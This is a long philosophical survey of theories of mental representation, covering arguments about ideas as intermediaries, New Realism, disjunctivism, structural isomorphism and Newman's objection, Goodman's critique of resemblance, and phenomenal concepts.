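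Premise 2 is too strong, because people often establish what something is like without observing it, as physicists do with electrons. A woman who had spent her whole life in one room with a map of Paris could not check it against the streets, but she might still have good reasons to trust it. Locke began to give reasons of this kind for believing in bodies. He pointed out that we cannot choose what we perceive and that our senses tend to confirm each other, and bodies would explain both facts. Berkeley objected that bodies explain nothing, because even those who believe in matter admit that they do not understand how a body could act on a mind. That does not seem decisive, since people had good reason to think that willow bark relieved pain long before anyone knew how.

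The argument therefore defeats a copy theory on which we have to discover the likeness by comparing the idea with the thing, but not the view that we infer external things as the best explanation of our ideas. Arnauld avoids the argument because he rejects premise 1. If my idea of the street is my seeing the street, I don't first know the idea and then wonder what it resembles. I may wonder whether I saw the street correctly, but I can look again.

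### An observer for every idea

Descartes's joke about eyes in the brain contains the germ of another argument:

1. To perceive anything, a person needs an inner item that stands for it.
2. The inner item helps only if the person perceives it.
3. So the person needs another inner item in order to perceive that one, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series, so nobody perceives anything.

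The usual reply is to limit premise 1 to things outside the mind and say that we perceive ideas directly. This stops the regress, but Reid complained in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785) that how the mind perceives an idea is no easier to understand than how it perceives a tree. Prichard's teacher, John Cook Wilson, thought this fault even worse than the theory's sceptical consequences, because the theory was supposed to explain what it is to apprehend something but assumes that we apprehend images.

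So the argument works against anyone who introduces ideas to explain perceiving in general. Malebranche can answer it, because he has a separate reason for thinking that we perceive ideas and trees differently, namely that only ideas are present to the mind. But this is not a good reason if Arnauld is right about presence.

One can also reject premise 2, which seems to be the better reply. The brain movements Descartes describes cause sensations without anyone having to inspect them. An act of perceiving can also occur without anyone perceiving it first. Arnauld thought that every perception includes some consciousness of itself, but he held that this consciousness belongs to the same act, so it does not start a series of perceptions.

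### Scepticism

The most famous complaint against ideas is that they cut us off from the world:

1. We know immediately only our own ideas.
2. All our ideas could be exactly as they are even if there were no bodies.
3. If so, we can know that there are bodies only by ruling out the possibility that there are none.
4. Nothing in our ideas rules it out.
5. So we do not know that there are bodies.

Dreams make premise 2 plausible, and Berkeley adds to the case by asking us to imagine a mind that receives the same sensations as ours, in the same order and just as vividly, without the help of external bodies. That mind would have every reason we have to believe in bodies. Berkeley took this to show that we should stop believing in matter. Reid thought that a theory with this consequence must rest on an earlier mistake, and he blamed premise 1 for a decline that ran from Descartes through Berkeley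 to Hume.

Reid's response will not persuade someone prepared to accept the conclusion. A representationalist can also reject premise 3, because we ordinarily say that people know things when their evidence is good, even if it does not rule out every alternative. The argument is a serious problem only for those who, like Descartes, want to reach certainty by starting from ideas.

It is also unclear how much better direct realists fare. They hold that we perceive outside things without first perceiving something inner. They deny premise 1, but Pasnau's point about dreamers counts against them too. They can reply that a person who is awake and looking at a tree can base her belief on the tree itself, and not just on an idea that a dreamer could share. Whether that helps depends on whether someone can have a good reason without being able to prove that she has it.

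These arguments make it hard to believe in ideas that we have to inspect, and Arnauld's alternative avoids most of them. But it doesn't answer the large question of what makes an act of perceiving a perception of *the sun*. Arnauld says that the sun has "objective being" in the perception, an older phrase for how something exists as the object of a thought. On one reading, he means that the sun itself, not a copy, exists in the mind when we think of it. William James and the New Realists made a much bolder claim of this kind.

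### The thing itself as the content of knowledge

In "Does 'Consciousness' Exist?" (1904), James asks readers to consider the room they are sitting in. Most people would say there is one room, while philosophers say there are two, a room outside and an image of it in the mind. James suggests that there is one item with two histories, just as one point can lie on two lines where they cross. It belongs to the history of the house, which carpenters built and where the room has stood for thirty years, and to the history of a reader who came in a moment ago. It would take an earthquake or a gang of workmen to destroy it as a room, but it ceases to be part of the reader's experience as soon as they shut their eyes.

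James called the material that enters into both histories "pure experience", and held that in itself it is neither mental nor physical. He did not extend the identity to all knowledge. In "A World of Pure Experience", from the same year, he imagines sitting in his library and thinking of Memorial Hall, ten minutes' walk away. He may have only a name or a dim image in mind, and even a clear image would not by itself make the thought about that building. The thought is about the hall because it could lead him there and he would then recognise the hall as what he had been thinking of.

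Six American philosophers, among them Ralph Barton Perry and Edwin Holt, went further in *The New Realism* (1912). They dropped pure experience but kept the claim that when someone knows a thing, the content of the knowledge is numerically the thing known. Aquinas and Koons claimed only a sameness of form, but for the New Realists the apple itself is part of an orchard and, while somebody sees it, part of a mind. Since their account has no copy, they don't need to explain how one gets its accuracy or meaning.

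Perry also tried to explain why Berkeley had seemed convincing. Nobody can point to something that no one has in mind, because pointing it out puts it in somebody's mind. Perry called this the ego-centric predicament. He argued that it limits which examples we can find but doesn't show that things depend on minds.

In a 1914 book, Holt explained consciousness by comparing the nervous system to a searchlight moving over a landscape at night. The beam selects part of the landscape, and that part stays outside the lamp. In Holt's view, the nervous system likewise selects part of its surroundings by responding to it, and what we call consciousness is that selected part, out in the world.

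### A bent stick, pink rats and a dead star

A second group of Americans, who called themselves Critical Realists, replied in *Essays in Critical Realism* (1920). One of them, Arthur Lovejoy, later argued against identity at length in *The Revolt Against Dualism* (1930). The objections all use the principle that if *a* and *b* are one thing, whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*.

A straight stick looks bent when half of it is in water. If the content of the experience is bent and the stick is straight, they cannot be the same thing. A coin looks round from above and elliptical from an angle, and a single coin cannot have both shapes. Holt answered that a camera also records such distortions, so they do not come from the mind. The stick really does have a bent shape relative to a viewpoint above the water, and the coin has a different shape relative to each position. This account is reasonable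 for cases that optics explains, but less convincing for the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A photograph shows the lines as equal, and the difference appears only when someone looks at them.

Hallucinations are even harder for New Realism to explain. A man with delirium tremens sees pink rats where there are none, so the content of his experience is not identical with any rats in the room. Holt held that unreal objects also have a kind of being, so the man is in contact with something. But the attraction of New Realism was that knowing something put us in touch with the real world. If a hallucination is also contact with an object, a New Realist needs another way to explain what is good about seeing a real rat.

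The third case is a star that no longer exists when somebody sees it. In February 1987, astronomers saw a star explode in a neighbouring galaxy more than 160,000 light years away. Earlier photographs show the star, although it had been gone for well over 100,000 years when astronomers took them. Anyone who saw it through a telescope in 1980 was aware of something. According to Lovejoy's argument, that something existed in 1980 and the star did not, so the two are not the same. Light from nearer objects is delayed too. Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach us, and even the light from a table takes some time.

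The Critical Realists held that we know things by means of data, such as a patch of colour, without returning to the view that the data are what we know. This is essentially Arnauld's reply, now directed against philosophers who rejected anything inner. Lovejoy and Roy Wood Sellars took data to be mental, while George Santayana and others took them to be characters, such as redness or roundness, which a mind can have before it whether or not anything possesses them. On this second view, when we see a thing accurately, the character before the mind is the same one the thing has. This is again partial identity, in a form Aquinas might have recognised. Its advantage over the New Realists' version is that it allows for error, since in a hallucination the character is there but the thing is missing.

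### Denying that good and bad cases share an experience

New Realism had few defenders by the middle of the century, but part of it returned. The argument from hallucination assumes that seeing a rat and hallucinating one involve the same kind of experience, and concludes that the experience cannot contain a rat in either case. From the 1960s on, J. M. Hinton, Paul Snowdon, John McDowell and M. G. F. Martin questioned this assumption. They argued that when it seems to me that there is a rat, either I am seeing a rat or I am in some other state that I cannot tell apart from seeing one. The two states need not share an experience, just as a lemon and a convincing wax lemon need not share an ingredient. The position is called disjunctivism because of this "either … or" form.

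Disjunctivism allows for what philosophers now call naive realism, the view that when I see a rat, the rat is a constituent of my experience, which could not have occurred without it. The rat and the experience are partially identical in the sense that one is part of the other. This is more modest than the New Realists' claim of 1912, because the experience may also include my point of view and my way of perceiving, which can account for much of the variation that the coin example was meant to illustrate.

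Naive realists often explain illusions by following J. L. Austin, who remarked in *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962) that a stick half in water looks just as one should expect a stick half in water to look. Bill Brewer builds on this remark, arguing that the stick looks bent because, from that viewpoint, it is similar in visible respects to bent sticks. His account needs no bent object, in the mind or outside it, to explain how the stick looks.

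The dead star is the least serious of the three objections. Lovejoy's argument requires that whatever we are aware of exists at the time we are aware of it. But people can stand in relations to things that no longer exist, such as a dead great-grandparent, and seeing may be such a relation. If so, the observer in 1980 saw the star as it had been. Someone who believes that only the present is real may find this hard to accept, but they will have similar difficulty explaining how a living person can be related to a dead great-grandparent.

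Hallucination remains difficult because it can have the same immediate cause as seeing. Suppose a surgeon makes my brain do exactly what it does when I see a rat. I hallucinate a rat, and some state of mine explains why there seems to me to be one. Since the same immediate cause should have the same immediate effect, I must also be in that state when I see a real rat. But if the state is enough to explain how things seem to me when I hallucinate, it should also be enough when I see a real rat, and the rat itself then appears to add nothing to the explanation.

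Martin replies that a hallucination of this sort has no mental nature of its own that could take over the explanation. All we can say about it is that the person cannot tell, by reflecting, that he is not seeing a rat. The hallucination seems as it does because seeing a rat seems that way, so the explanation still depends on the real case. This reply is consistent and blocks the argument, but when we cannot tell two things apart, we normally expect them to share something that explains why, and Martin asks us not to expect that here. Critics also ask how the account applies to a dog, which may hallucinate but presumably does not reflect on whether it is seeing something. Martin answers that the test concerns what could be known by reflection, whoever does the reflecting, but it is then less clear what we learn about the dog from the test.

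### Manzotti's apple

Riccardo Manzotti has revived the full identity claim in *The Spread Mind* (2017) and in later papers on what he calls mind-object identity. When I see a red apple, he says, my experience is the apple. Neuroscientists have looked inside the head for something with the properties of the experience and have found nothing red, round and shiny. The apple has all these properties, so he concludes that it is a better candidate for being the experience than anything in the head.

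Manzotti accounts for variation between observers by treating objects as relative to bodies, much as a car's speed is relative to something else. A person with ordinary colour vision and a person who is colour-blind pick out different objects on the same table, and both objects are physical. The star is present in the only sense he thinks important, because it is affecting the observer's body now. On his account, dreams and hallucinations are delayed perceptions of things the person encountered earlier, sometimes in new combinations. A hallucination of a pink elephant consists of some pink things and some elephant from the person's past.

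To its credit, this view predicts that nobody should dream or hallucinate a basic quality, such as a colour, that he has never encountered. People who are blind from birth do not seem to see colours in their dreams, which fits the prediction but also fits the ordinary view that the visual parts of the brain need early experience to develop normally. There is some evidence against the prediction from Vilayanur Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard, who in 2001 described a colour-blind man with synaesthesia, a condition in which letters or numbers produce experiences of colour. He said that numbers gave him colours he had never seen in the world. This is only one man's report, but if it is accurate, his experience of those colours could hardly be identical with coloured things he had seen.

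Dreaming of a pink elephant is a problem for Manzotti even without such evidence. Suppose the pink came from a dress and the elephant from a zoo. Both the dress and the elephant may be real, but they are not a pink elephant, either separately or together. Manzotti can say that they form a single object relative to the dreamer's body. But then something about the dreamer has put them together, and it is natural to look for it in the brain, where his opponents would call it a representation.

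The naive realist's claim that a thing we see can be part of our seeing it seems the most defensible of the identity claims in this tradition. The arguments against go-betweens do not establish even this claim, since Arnauld's acts and Descartes's unobserved brain movements also require no inner observer. The claim's main support is that it fits how perceiving seems to us. Its main weakness is hallucination, where its defenders must leave unexplained something that their opponents can explain.

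Complete identity is much less plausible, and it would not give us a theory of symbols. An apple is not about an apple and cannot be mistaken about one, so if my experience is the apple, it has no content that could be false. Manzotti is willing to give up talk of inner representation altogether. But people also think about apples they ate last year, apples they hope to grow and golden apples that never existed. James saw that sharing an item with the world would not explain his thought of a building ten minutes away, and he had to appeal to what the thought could lead him to do.

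## The 1920s to the 1970s: shared structure in place of likeness

While the New Realists tried to put the apple itself into the mind, logicians were working with the more abstract idea that two things can share an arrangement of parts. A score and a symphony can share an arrangement even though one is ink on paper and the other is sound. Isaac (2019) traces the idea in *The Allegory of Isomorphism* to nineteenth-century geometry and set theory, where mathematicians tested whether two systems were the same by pairing off their parts. Ludwig Wittgenstein (1922) applied it to language in *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, and Bertrand Russell (1927) applied it to what we can know of the physical world in *The Analysis of Matter*.

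### The picture theory

In a notebook entry of 1914, Wittgenstein mentions a law court in Paris that used dolls and other models to represent a motor accident. Suppose a toy lorry and a toy car stand for the real vehicles, and a witness puts the toy lorry to the left of the toy car. On Wittgenstein's account, the fact that the toys are arranged this way represents that the real lorry was to the left of the real car. A list of the toys would not represent an accident, just as a list of names does not make a statement. He treats sentences the same way. In "Anna loves Ben", the fact that the two names stand on either side of "loves", in that order, represents that Anna loves Ben.

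The elements of a picture of this kind must be correlated with objects and be able to combine in the ways those objects can. Wittgenstein calls the actual arrangement of the elements the picture's structure, and the possibility of that arrangement its form of representation. He means this form when he writes that in the picture and the pictured "there must be something identical". Toys can picture the positions of vehicles directly because they too can stand to the left of one another. A score has less in common with the music, since marks on paper have no pitch, but higher and lower marks can form the same pattern as higher and lower notes. The score still shares with the music what Wittgenstein calls logical form, which he thinks every picture must have.

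The theory can explain false pictures because the toys and the vehicles share only a possible arrangement. If the lorry was on the right, the toys still represent it as on the left, since it could have been there. We have to compare the picture with reality to find out whether it is true. Aristotle's doctrine had more trouble explaining error. Wittgenstein also does not need to explain why a toy that shares the lorry's form is not a lorry, because form in his sense is only a way things can combine.

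Wittgenstein says less about the correlations, which he compares to feelers with which the picture touches reality. In court, a witness can set up a correlation by saying "this is the lorry", but only if the witness can already think of the lorry. Wittgenstein holds that we connect a sentence with a situation by thinking, and that a thought is itself a logical picture. This leaves open what connects the parts of the thought with the world.

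His friend Piero Sraffa, an economist, raised a different objection. According to Norman Malcolm's memoir of Wittgenstein, Sraffa brushed the underside of his chin with his fingertips, a Neapolitan gesture of contempt, and asked what its logical form was. The gesture means something although it has no parts that stand for things. Malcolm reports that this helped weaken Wittgenstein's commitment to the picture theory, which he later abandoned. It seems reasonable to defend the theory by limiting it to symbols that represent arrangements, but then it no longer requires all representations to share form with what they represent.

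### Russell on what we know of matter

Russell held that we learn about physical things only through their effects on us. If two patches of a wall look different, he reasoned, the events that cause those perceptions must also differ. We can therefore use the pattern of differences among our perceptions to infer a pattern of differences among their causes, but not that the causes resemble the perceptions in any other way. He concluded that we can infer the structure of the physical world, which mathematical logic can express, but not its intrinsic qualities.

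Russell noted that a person who can see knows things that a blind person does not, but a blind person can still know the whole of physics. The equations for light don't depend on what red looks like. Descartes had already given up first-order resemblance between perceptions and things while keeping a correspondence. Russell made the correspondence the limit of what we can know, so it became important to say exactly how much we can learn from a correspondence.

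### Structure-preserving maps

Take a set of vehicles with a relation R among them, and a set of referents with a relation S among them. A function *f* assigns one referent to each vehicle. It preserves structure if, for any vehicles *a* and *b*,

R(*a*, *b*) holds exactly when S(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) holds.

"Exactly when" makes this condition stricter than Williams's definition, which requires only that S hold wherever R does. A map that showed towns but no roads would satisfy Williams's definition for "joined by a road", because no two dots on it are joined and so no pair could fail. Under the two-way condition, every missing road is a mismatch.

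An isomorphism is a structure-preserving map that pairs the members of two sets one to one, with nothing left over. A homomorphism need not do this, so two vehicles may share a referent and some referents may have no vehicle. Many mathematicians also allow a homomorphism to satisfy only the one-way condition. Most useful representations, including street maps, are at best homomorphic to what they represent. Isaac's example is perspective drawing, where the function runs from the scene to the paper. Many points in the scene can map to one point in the drawing, but the drawing preserves which points lie between which others.

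These terms apply only once someone has specified which relations matter. Isaac illustrates this with the whole numbers and the fractions. They can be paired one to one, so they are isomorphic as bare sets. But they are not isomorphic when ordered by size, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions, while there is no whole number between 2 and 3.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman (1928) argued in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that Russell's claim was incomplete in this way and therefore had almost no content.

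Lyon, Vienne, Valence and Avignon lie in that order along a road in south-east France. If we ignore the places in between, Lyon is next to Vienne, Vienne to Valence, and Valence to Avignon. Now take any four activations from a language model, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, perhaps computed while it processed a soup recipe. Do they have the same structure as the towns along the road?

The four activations can be paired one-to-one with the four towns in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. One of these pairs *a* with Lyon, *b* with Vienne, *c* with Valence and *d* with Avignon. We can define a relation R on the activations, called "next to", that holds between two activations exactly when their towns are next to each other. R then holds between *a* and *b*, *b* and *c*, and *c* and *d*. The pairing is an isomorphism because we defined R to make it one.

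Any of the other 23 pairings would have worked as well. Reversing a pairing, so that *a* goes with Avignon and *d* with Lyon, gives the same neighbours, so the 24 pairings produce 12 distinct "next to" relations on the activations. Each matches the road perfectly. We could have known there would be a match without looking at the activations, because any four would have matched.

The construction works for any number of things and any relation S. We choose a one-to-one pairing *f* and let R(*a*, *b*) hold exactly when S(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) does. In logic a relation is only a set of pairs, so we can choose whichever pairs we need. In a passage Isaac quotes, Newman concludes that we can give a set of objects any structure we like, as long as the set has the right number of members.

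Newman applied the example's argument to the world instead of the vehicles. Russell had said that physical things stand in some relation with a certain structure, but that we do not know which relation. By the same construction, such a relation always exists if there are enough things. So all Russell's physicist could learn from experience about the world beyond perception was how many things it contained.

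The claim about the activations gains content once we fix R before making the comparison. Suppose we decide to call two activations neighbours if they are among the three closest pairs, measuring distance between their lists of numbers. Four activations make six pairs, and there are 20 ways of choosing three of them:

- In 12 of the 20, the links form a chain, which matches the road.
- In 4, one activation is linked to each of the others, like a hub with spokes.
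- In the last 4, three activations form a triangle and the fourth is left out.

The soup activations can now fail to match the road, but a match is still weak evidence. If all 20 sets of links were equally likely, the activations would match more than half the time, because we could still choose which activation went with which town. If we also fix the pairing, by using the activations for the towns' names and matching each with its own town, only one of the 20 sets fits. In a real network the 20 would not be equally likely, so a researcher would have to calculate the odds of a chance match. But the example shows that most of the content of a claim about shared structure comes from choices made before the comparison.

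### Can the relations be chosen without cheating?

Russell accepted the force of the objection in an April 1928 letter to Newman. According to Isaac, he suggested that we know at least one relation directly, not just by its structure. This was "co-punctuality", roughly the relation between events that overlap at a single point of space and time, which we can perceive among our own experiences. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the published letter, and that readers have therefore misunderstood how Russell saw the challenge. On either reading, a relation that we know directly would block the construction, but Russell would have to give up the claim that we know *only* structure.

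Later philosophers looked for relations that deserve special treatment whether or not anyone perceives them. David Lewis held that some relations are more natural than others, and that only the more natural ones count when we ask what a theory describes. "Is hotter than" would qualify, but the relation we invented for the soup activations would not. This blocks the objection, but it requires a large assumption about the world. It also doesn't fully solve the problem for neural networks, where several quite natural measures of distance can give different results about which activations are close.

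Isaac thinks we can do without that assumption, because anyone who seriously claims an isomorphism already has some candidate relations in mind. His main target is an argument by Hilary Putnam that resembles Newman's. Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary physical object runs every simple computer program. For example, if we divide a rock's history into stages and label each stage with a state of an adding program, the rock counts as "adding". Isaac replies that nobody would accept a proof of this kind in mathematics. Re-ordering the fractions so that they match the whole numbers would not show that the two match in order of size.

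He contrasts Putnam's method with the work of the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells in a cat's visual cortex in the late 1950s. They knew that nerves connected the eye to these cells, but not which features of the scene made a given cell fire. Spots of light had no effect. Then a slide slipped too far in the projector, a line moved across the cat's field of view, and a cell fired. Hubel and Wiesel had to find a feature that affected the cell through the wiring of the visual system, and could not just decide what the cell corresponded to.

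The example supports Isaac's requirement that there be a reason for a match, such as a mechanism that produces it. His claim that the relations get their special status from the practice of investigators is less convincing as an account of what makes something a representation. Cats' brains presumably responded to edges the same way before anyone investigated them, so the mechanism seems a better candidate for what separates a real match from an invented one. Since the late 1980s, many philosophers have also required that the system exploit the match.

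Even a match that nobody invented doesn't settle what the vehicles represent. A chain of four activations fits the road in both directions, so its structure alone doesn't determine whether *a* stands for Lyon or Avignon. It also fits four floors of a building or four days of the week. Johnson (2002) calls this the uniqueness problem in *Structural Semantics*, where she defends the view that a mental state represents something exactly when there is a homomorphism from the state to that thing. She offers several replies, but grants that those in the first four chapters don't solve one version of the problem.

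A theory of this sort also has difficulty explaining error, and Johnson agrees that any account must allow for error. If a map represents whatever it matches, then a map that puts Valence north of Vienne is a true map of some other road rather than a false map of this one. The *Tractatus* avoids this result because it uses the correlations, rather than the match, to pick out the referents, and the arrangement can then be right or wrong about them. Separating the two roles seems correct, but it means that structure alone cannot explain reference.

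### Goodman against resemblance

In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman attacked the idea that pictures represent by likeness. He pointed out that everything resembles itself as closely as possible, but few things represent themselves. Resemblance also runs in both directions. A portrait of the Duke of Wellington resembles the Duke as much as he resembles it, yet he does not represent the portrait. Two cars from the same assembly line are very alike, but neither is a picture of the other. A painting of a castle is in most respects more like another painting than like a castle.

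All this applies to structure as well. Every system is isomorphic to itself, and any isomorphism from vehicles to referents can be reversed to give one from referents to vehicles. A homomorphism often cannot be reversed, because two vehicles may share a referent, but every system is still homomorphic to itself.

These examples show that likeness is not enough for representation, but it may still be necessary. A one-way relation can depend on one that holds in both directions, as being someone's elder sister depends on the two being siblings. Similarly, a picture might need to resemble its subject, and also need something else that makes it represent the subject rather than the reverse.

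Goodman also argued that everything resembles everything else in some respect, and made this precise in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972). Suppose that any collection of things counts as a property that its members share. The four towns form 16 collections, including the empty one. Lyon and Vienne are together in exactly four: the pair itself, the pair with Valence, the pair with Avignon, and all four towns. The same is true of every other pair, each of which is together in exactly four collections. With *n* things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties of this kind, so if all these properties count equally, no two things are more alike than any other two. This is Newman's difficulty applied to first-order resemblance, and the remedy is again to choose the relevant properties beforehand.

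His third argument is that almost anything can stand for almost anything else. Someone describing the accident over dinner could use a salt cellar for the lorry and a fork for the car. So a symbol need not resemble what it represents, at least where people can agree on what stands for what. Defenders of mental likeness can fairly answer that people can make such agreements only if they can already think about lorries, and that nobody has agreed on what a brain state stands for. Something other than agreement must therefore connect thoughts with things, but it could be a causal link or a function rather than a likeness.

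### A defence of resemblance for pictures

Blumson (2014), in *Resemblance and Representation*, defends the common view that words represent by convention and pictures by resemblance. His claim is about depiction, which he takes to include figurative paintings, sculptures, photographs and maps. The salt cellar example does not count against this claim, because a salt cellar can represent a lorry without depicting it. He argues that the objections to resemblance are versions of familiar problems in the philosophy of language, and that the same solutions work for both.

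He draws partly on Paul Grice's analysis of what speakers mean. Roughly, to mean something is to intend to produce a response in an audience partly by getting them to recognise that intention. A speaker makes the intention clear with conventional words, and a painter can do so with a likeness. On this approach, the portrait represents the Duke because the painter intends viewers to think of him, and its resemblance to him helps them recognise that intention. The Duke resembles the portrait too, but he does not represent it, because nobody intends him to make people think of it.

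The approach also helps when a picture resembles too many things. Blumson opens his book with a passage from Casanova's memoirs about a portrait that resembled two women who did not resemble each other. The painter's intention could settle which of them it depicted, though likeness could not. Similarly, the word "bank" alone doesn't show whether a speaker means a river bank or a place to keep money.

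Blumson allows one work to represent in both ways. A painting of a signboard that reads "danger" depicts the signboard and represents danger through a word. In *Animal Farm*, the words describe pigs taking over a farm, and the events of the story may depict the Russian Revolution by resembling it. This resemblance is between two series of events and doesn't depend on how anything looks.

These replies deal well with Goodman's examples about direction. But they rely on the intentions of painters and viewers, and an intention is already about something. The replies can therefore explain how a portrait represents the Duke to people who can think of him, but not what makes their thoughts be about him.

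### What is in the suitcase?

In 2024, a participant in an online discussion raised another counterexample, which concerns thoughts directly. Suppose a traveller on a train wonders what is in a stranger's suitcase, and it contains only a sock. She is then thinking about a sock without knowing it, and nothing in her head needs to resemble one, even in structure. If she guesses that the suitcase contains an apple, her idea may match apples well, but her guess is still about the sock, and it is wrong.

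The other participant replied that her model of the world does correspond to the sock in some respects. She knows that it is in the suitcase, is a physical object and is smaller than a bulldozer. He saw nothing special about the case, because our knowledge of anything is partial, even of things in plain view.

He is right that she is not wholly ignorant, but what she knows fits an apple equally well. Her thought is about the sock because the sock is in the suitcase, not because it matches her idea better than other things do. The content of her thought is something like "whatever is in that suitcase", and the world determines the referent. A defender of resemblance can still say that her ideas of a suitcase and of one thing being inside another represent by resemblance, and that she combines them to refer to something she has never seen. This position is reasonable, but it makes resemblance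 a theory of some basic ideas and needs a further account of how thinkers use them to think about everything else.

### Measuring structure: the shapes of US states

Philosophers had discussed structural resemblance without measuring it in anyone's mind. In *Second-Order Isomorphism of Internal Representations* (1970), the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed a way to measure it. They looked for a structural resemblance in which, as Amiri and Marsolek put it in *Depicting second-order isomorphism and "depictive" representations*, similarities between mental representations correspond to similarities between things in the world. Shepard and Chipman argued that a person who sees or imagines a square need not have something square in the brain, any more than the neurons that respond to a green square need to be green.

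Shepard and Chipman took 15 US states, which form 105 pairs, and asked people to judge how similar the two states in each pair were in shape. In one condition people had only the names, so they had to rely on memory. In the other they could see the outlines. The two sets of judgements were very similar. Further analysis showed that in both conditions people were responding to identifiable features of the real outlines, such as whether a border is straight or irregular.

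The design meets Newman's demand because the researchers fixed both the pairing and the relation in advance. They paired the remembered Colorado with the outline of Colorado, and the relation was similarity in shape. If they had been free to pair names with outlines as they liked, they could have picked the best of about 1.3 trillion pairings. With the pairing fixed, a close match across 105 pairs of states could hardly be an accident. The method also works without knowing what the internal representations are made of, which is one reason researchers now use tables of similarities to compare neural networks.

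Both sets of judgements came from human observers, so the main comparison was between remembering shapes and seeing them. Berkeley would have said that it compared ideas with ideas. The analysis of the outlines partly answers this objection by connecting the judgements with features that anyone can measure on a map. It is harder to tell what form the memories took, because a person who remembered in words that Colorado is a rectangle and that Florida has a long peninsula could have given many of the same answers without picturing either state.

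Shepard's later work raised the same question. In 1971 he and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two drawings of block figures and asked whether they depicted the same object from different angles. When they did, the time people took to say so increased linearly with the angle between the two views, as if they were turning the object in their minds at a steady rate. Geoffrey Hinton, later famous for his work on neural networks, accepted that such results show an internal representation passing through states that correspond to the intermediate orientations. But he noted, as Shepard recognised, that this does not show that the representation is laid out in space like the object. A list of numbers that changed in small steps could produce the same pattern of times.

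## After 1968: symbols that contain what they refer to

Some symbols contain what they refer to, whereas a list of numbers can match an object's layout without sharing any part with it. In the sentence "'Paris' has five letters", the subject refers to the word between its quotation marks, so it is partially identical to its referent in the most literal sense. Several philosophers have proposed that our thoughts about our own pains and colour experiences contain those experiences in much the same way.

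### Words in quotation marks

The ink between the quotation marks is one instance, or token, of the word "Paris", while the whole expression refers to the word in general, or the type. Balog (2012), in *Acquaintance and the Mind-Body Problem*, adds that the marks need not enclose a word. If someone placed a cat between two large quotation marks as a joke, people would understand that the result referred to cats.

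Containing a word is not enough to refer to it. "Paris is crowded in June" contains the word "Paris" but refers to the city, not the word. "Comparison" contains the same five letters in the same order but has nothing to do with Paris or its name. Containment isn't necessary either, since "the name of the French capital" refers to the word without containing it.

In English, a convention about quotation marks makes the difference. Balog describes what speakers have learned when they master it. They are ready to accept, without checking any facts, every sentence of the form

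"x" refers to x

in which the same word replaces both x's. Something also has to settle how much the expression covers. "Dog" in quotation marks might refer to every printed token of the word, or to spoken ones as well, though the ink between the marks is the same. Balog's answer is that it depends on which other tokens the speaker would count as the same word.

Donald Davidson argued in "Quotation" (1979) that quotation marks alone refer, by pointing at the token between them, so the quoted word is not part of the referring expression. But he would agree that the token helps to identify the referent only because the marks direct us to it.

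### A tailor's swatch

Goodman described a similar case in *Languages of Art*, the 1968 book in which he argued that representation does not depend on resemblance. A tailor's swatch shows customers the colour and weave of a cloth by having that colour and weave. Goodman called this exemplification, meaning that the swatch has a property and also refers to it. The swatch also has a size, shape and age, but it normally doesn't refer to them. He later illustrated this with a story about a woman who ordered upholstery fabric exactly like the sample and received several hundred small pieces with zigzag edges, because the shop had copied the sample's size and shape too.

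Tailors and their customers use a swatch as a sample of its colour and weave. In a lesson on how to cut swatches, the same piece of cloth could exemplify its size. A swatch can exemplify only properties it has, so a red one cannot exemplify green, but which of those properties it exemplifies depends on how people use it.

A symbol can exemplify only properties it has, so a swatch cannot misrepresent its own colour. But a faded swatch can still mislead a customer about the colour of the bolt of cloth, which is what she wants to know.

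Whether the swatch contains its referent depends on whether red things share a single redness, which philosophers have long disputed. Goodman thought they do not. He held that the swatch refers to a label that applies to it, such as the word "red", which the swatch does not contain.

### Concepts made of experiences

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she first sees a red rose, she seems to learn something new, namely what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical, is false. Many physicalists reply that Mary has gained only a new way of thinking about a brain state she already knew about. They call this way of thinking a phenomenal concept, meaning a concept of an experience in terms of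 what it is like to have it.

In *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), David Papineau proposed that such a concept has the form "the experience: ___", where either the experience itself or an imagined version of it fills the blank. On Balog's related account, when a person attends to a pain she is having and thinks about how it feels, the pain becomes part of her concept of it. Balog means that the concept could not occur without the pain, not that the pain is a spatial part of it. If pains are brain states, the neural activity that realises the concept is also what the concept refers to.

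David Chalmers, who thinks that experiences are not physical, put forward a version of the account in 2003. Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, quotes Chalmers's remark that the referent is "somehow present inside the concept's sense". Both physicalists and their opponents can therefore accept the account, but physicalists have more to gain from it. If it explains why experience seems so different from anything physical, that appearance is no longer good evidence that experience is different.

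### Why these thoughts cannot miss

Brian Loar had earlier suggested that phenomenal concepts track experiences. Balog takes this to mean that the concept and the pain are separate states linked by causation. If so, someone could apply the concept to a present pain and feel no pain. Balog thinks this is impossible, and her own account rules it out because the judgement "I am having *this*", made while attending to a pain, contains the pain and so must be true.

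"This sentence contains the word 'Paris'" is true whenever anyone writes it, because it contains the word. Balog draws a comparison with Tyler Burge's example of the thought "I am thinking that there may be life on another planet", which is true whenever someone thinks it.

The guarantee doesn't extend to the judgement that a pain is worse than yesterday's, or that it comes from a tooth and not the jaw. A child who copies out the sentence about "Paris" without understanding it also writes something that cannot be false. So the account still has to explain how the person in pain understands what she is judging, and the presence of the pain in her judgement doesn't seem to be enough.

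Goff makes a similar argument against physicalism in *Real Acquaintance and Physicalism*. He imagines trying to guess his friend David's favourite property. He can refer to it as "David's favourite property" from the start, but he learns what it is for something to have that property only when David tells him it is sphericity and he can think of a surface whose points are all the same distance from the centre. Goff argues that attending to agony likewise tells us what it is for someone to feel agony. If agony were the firing of certain nerve fibres, attending to it should therefore reveal this, but it doesn't.

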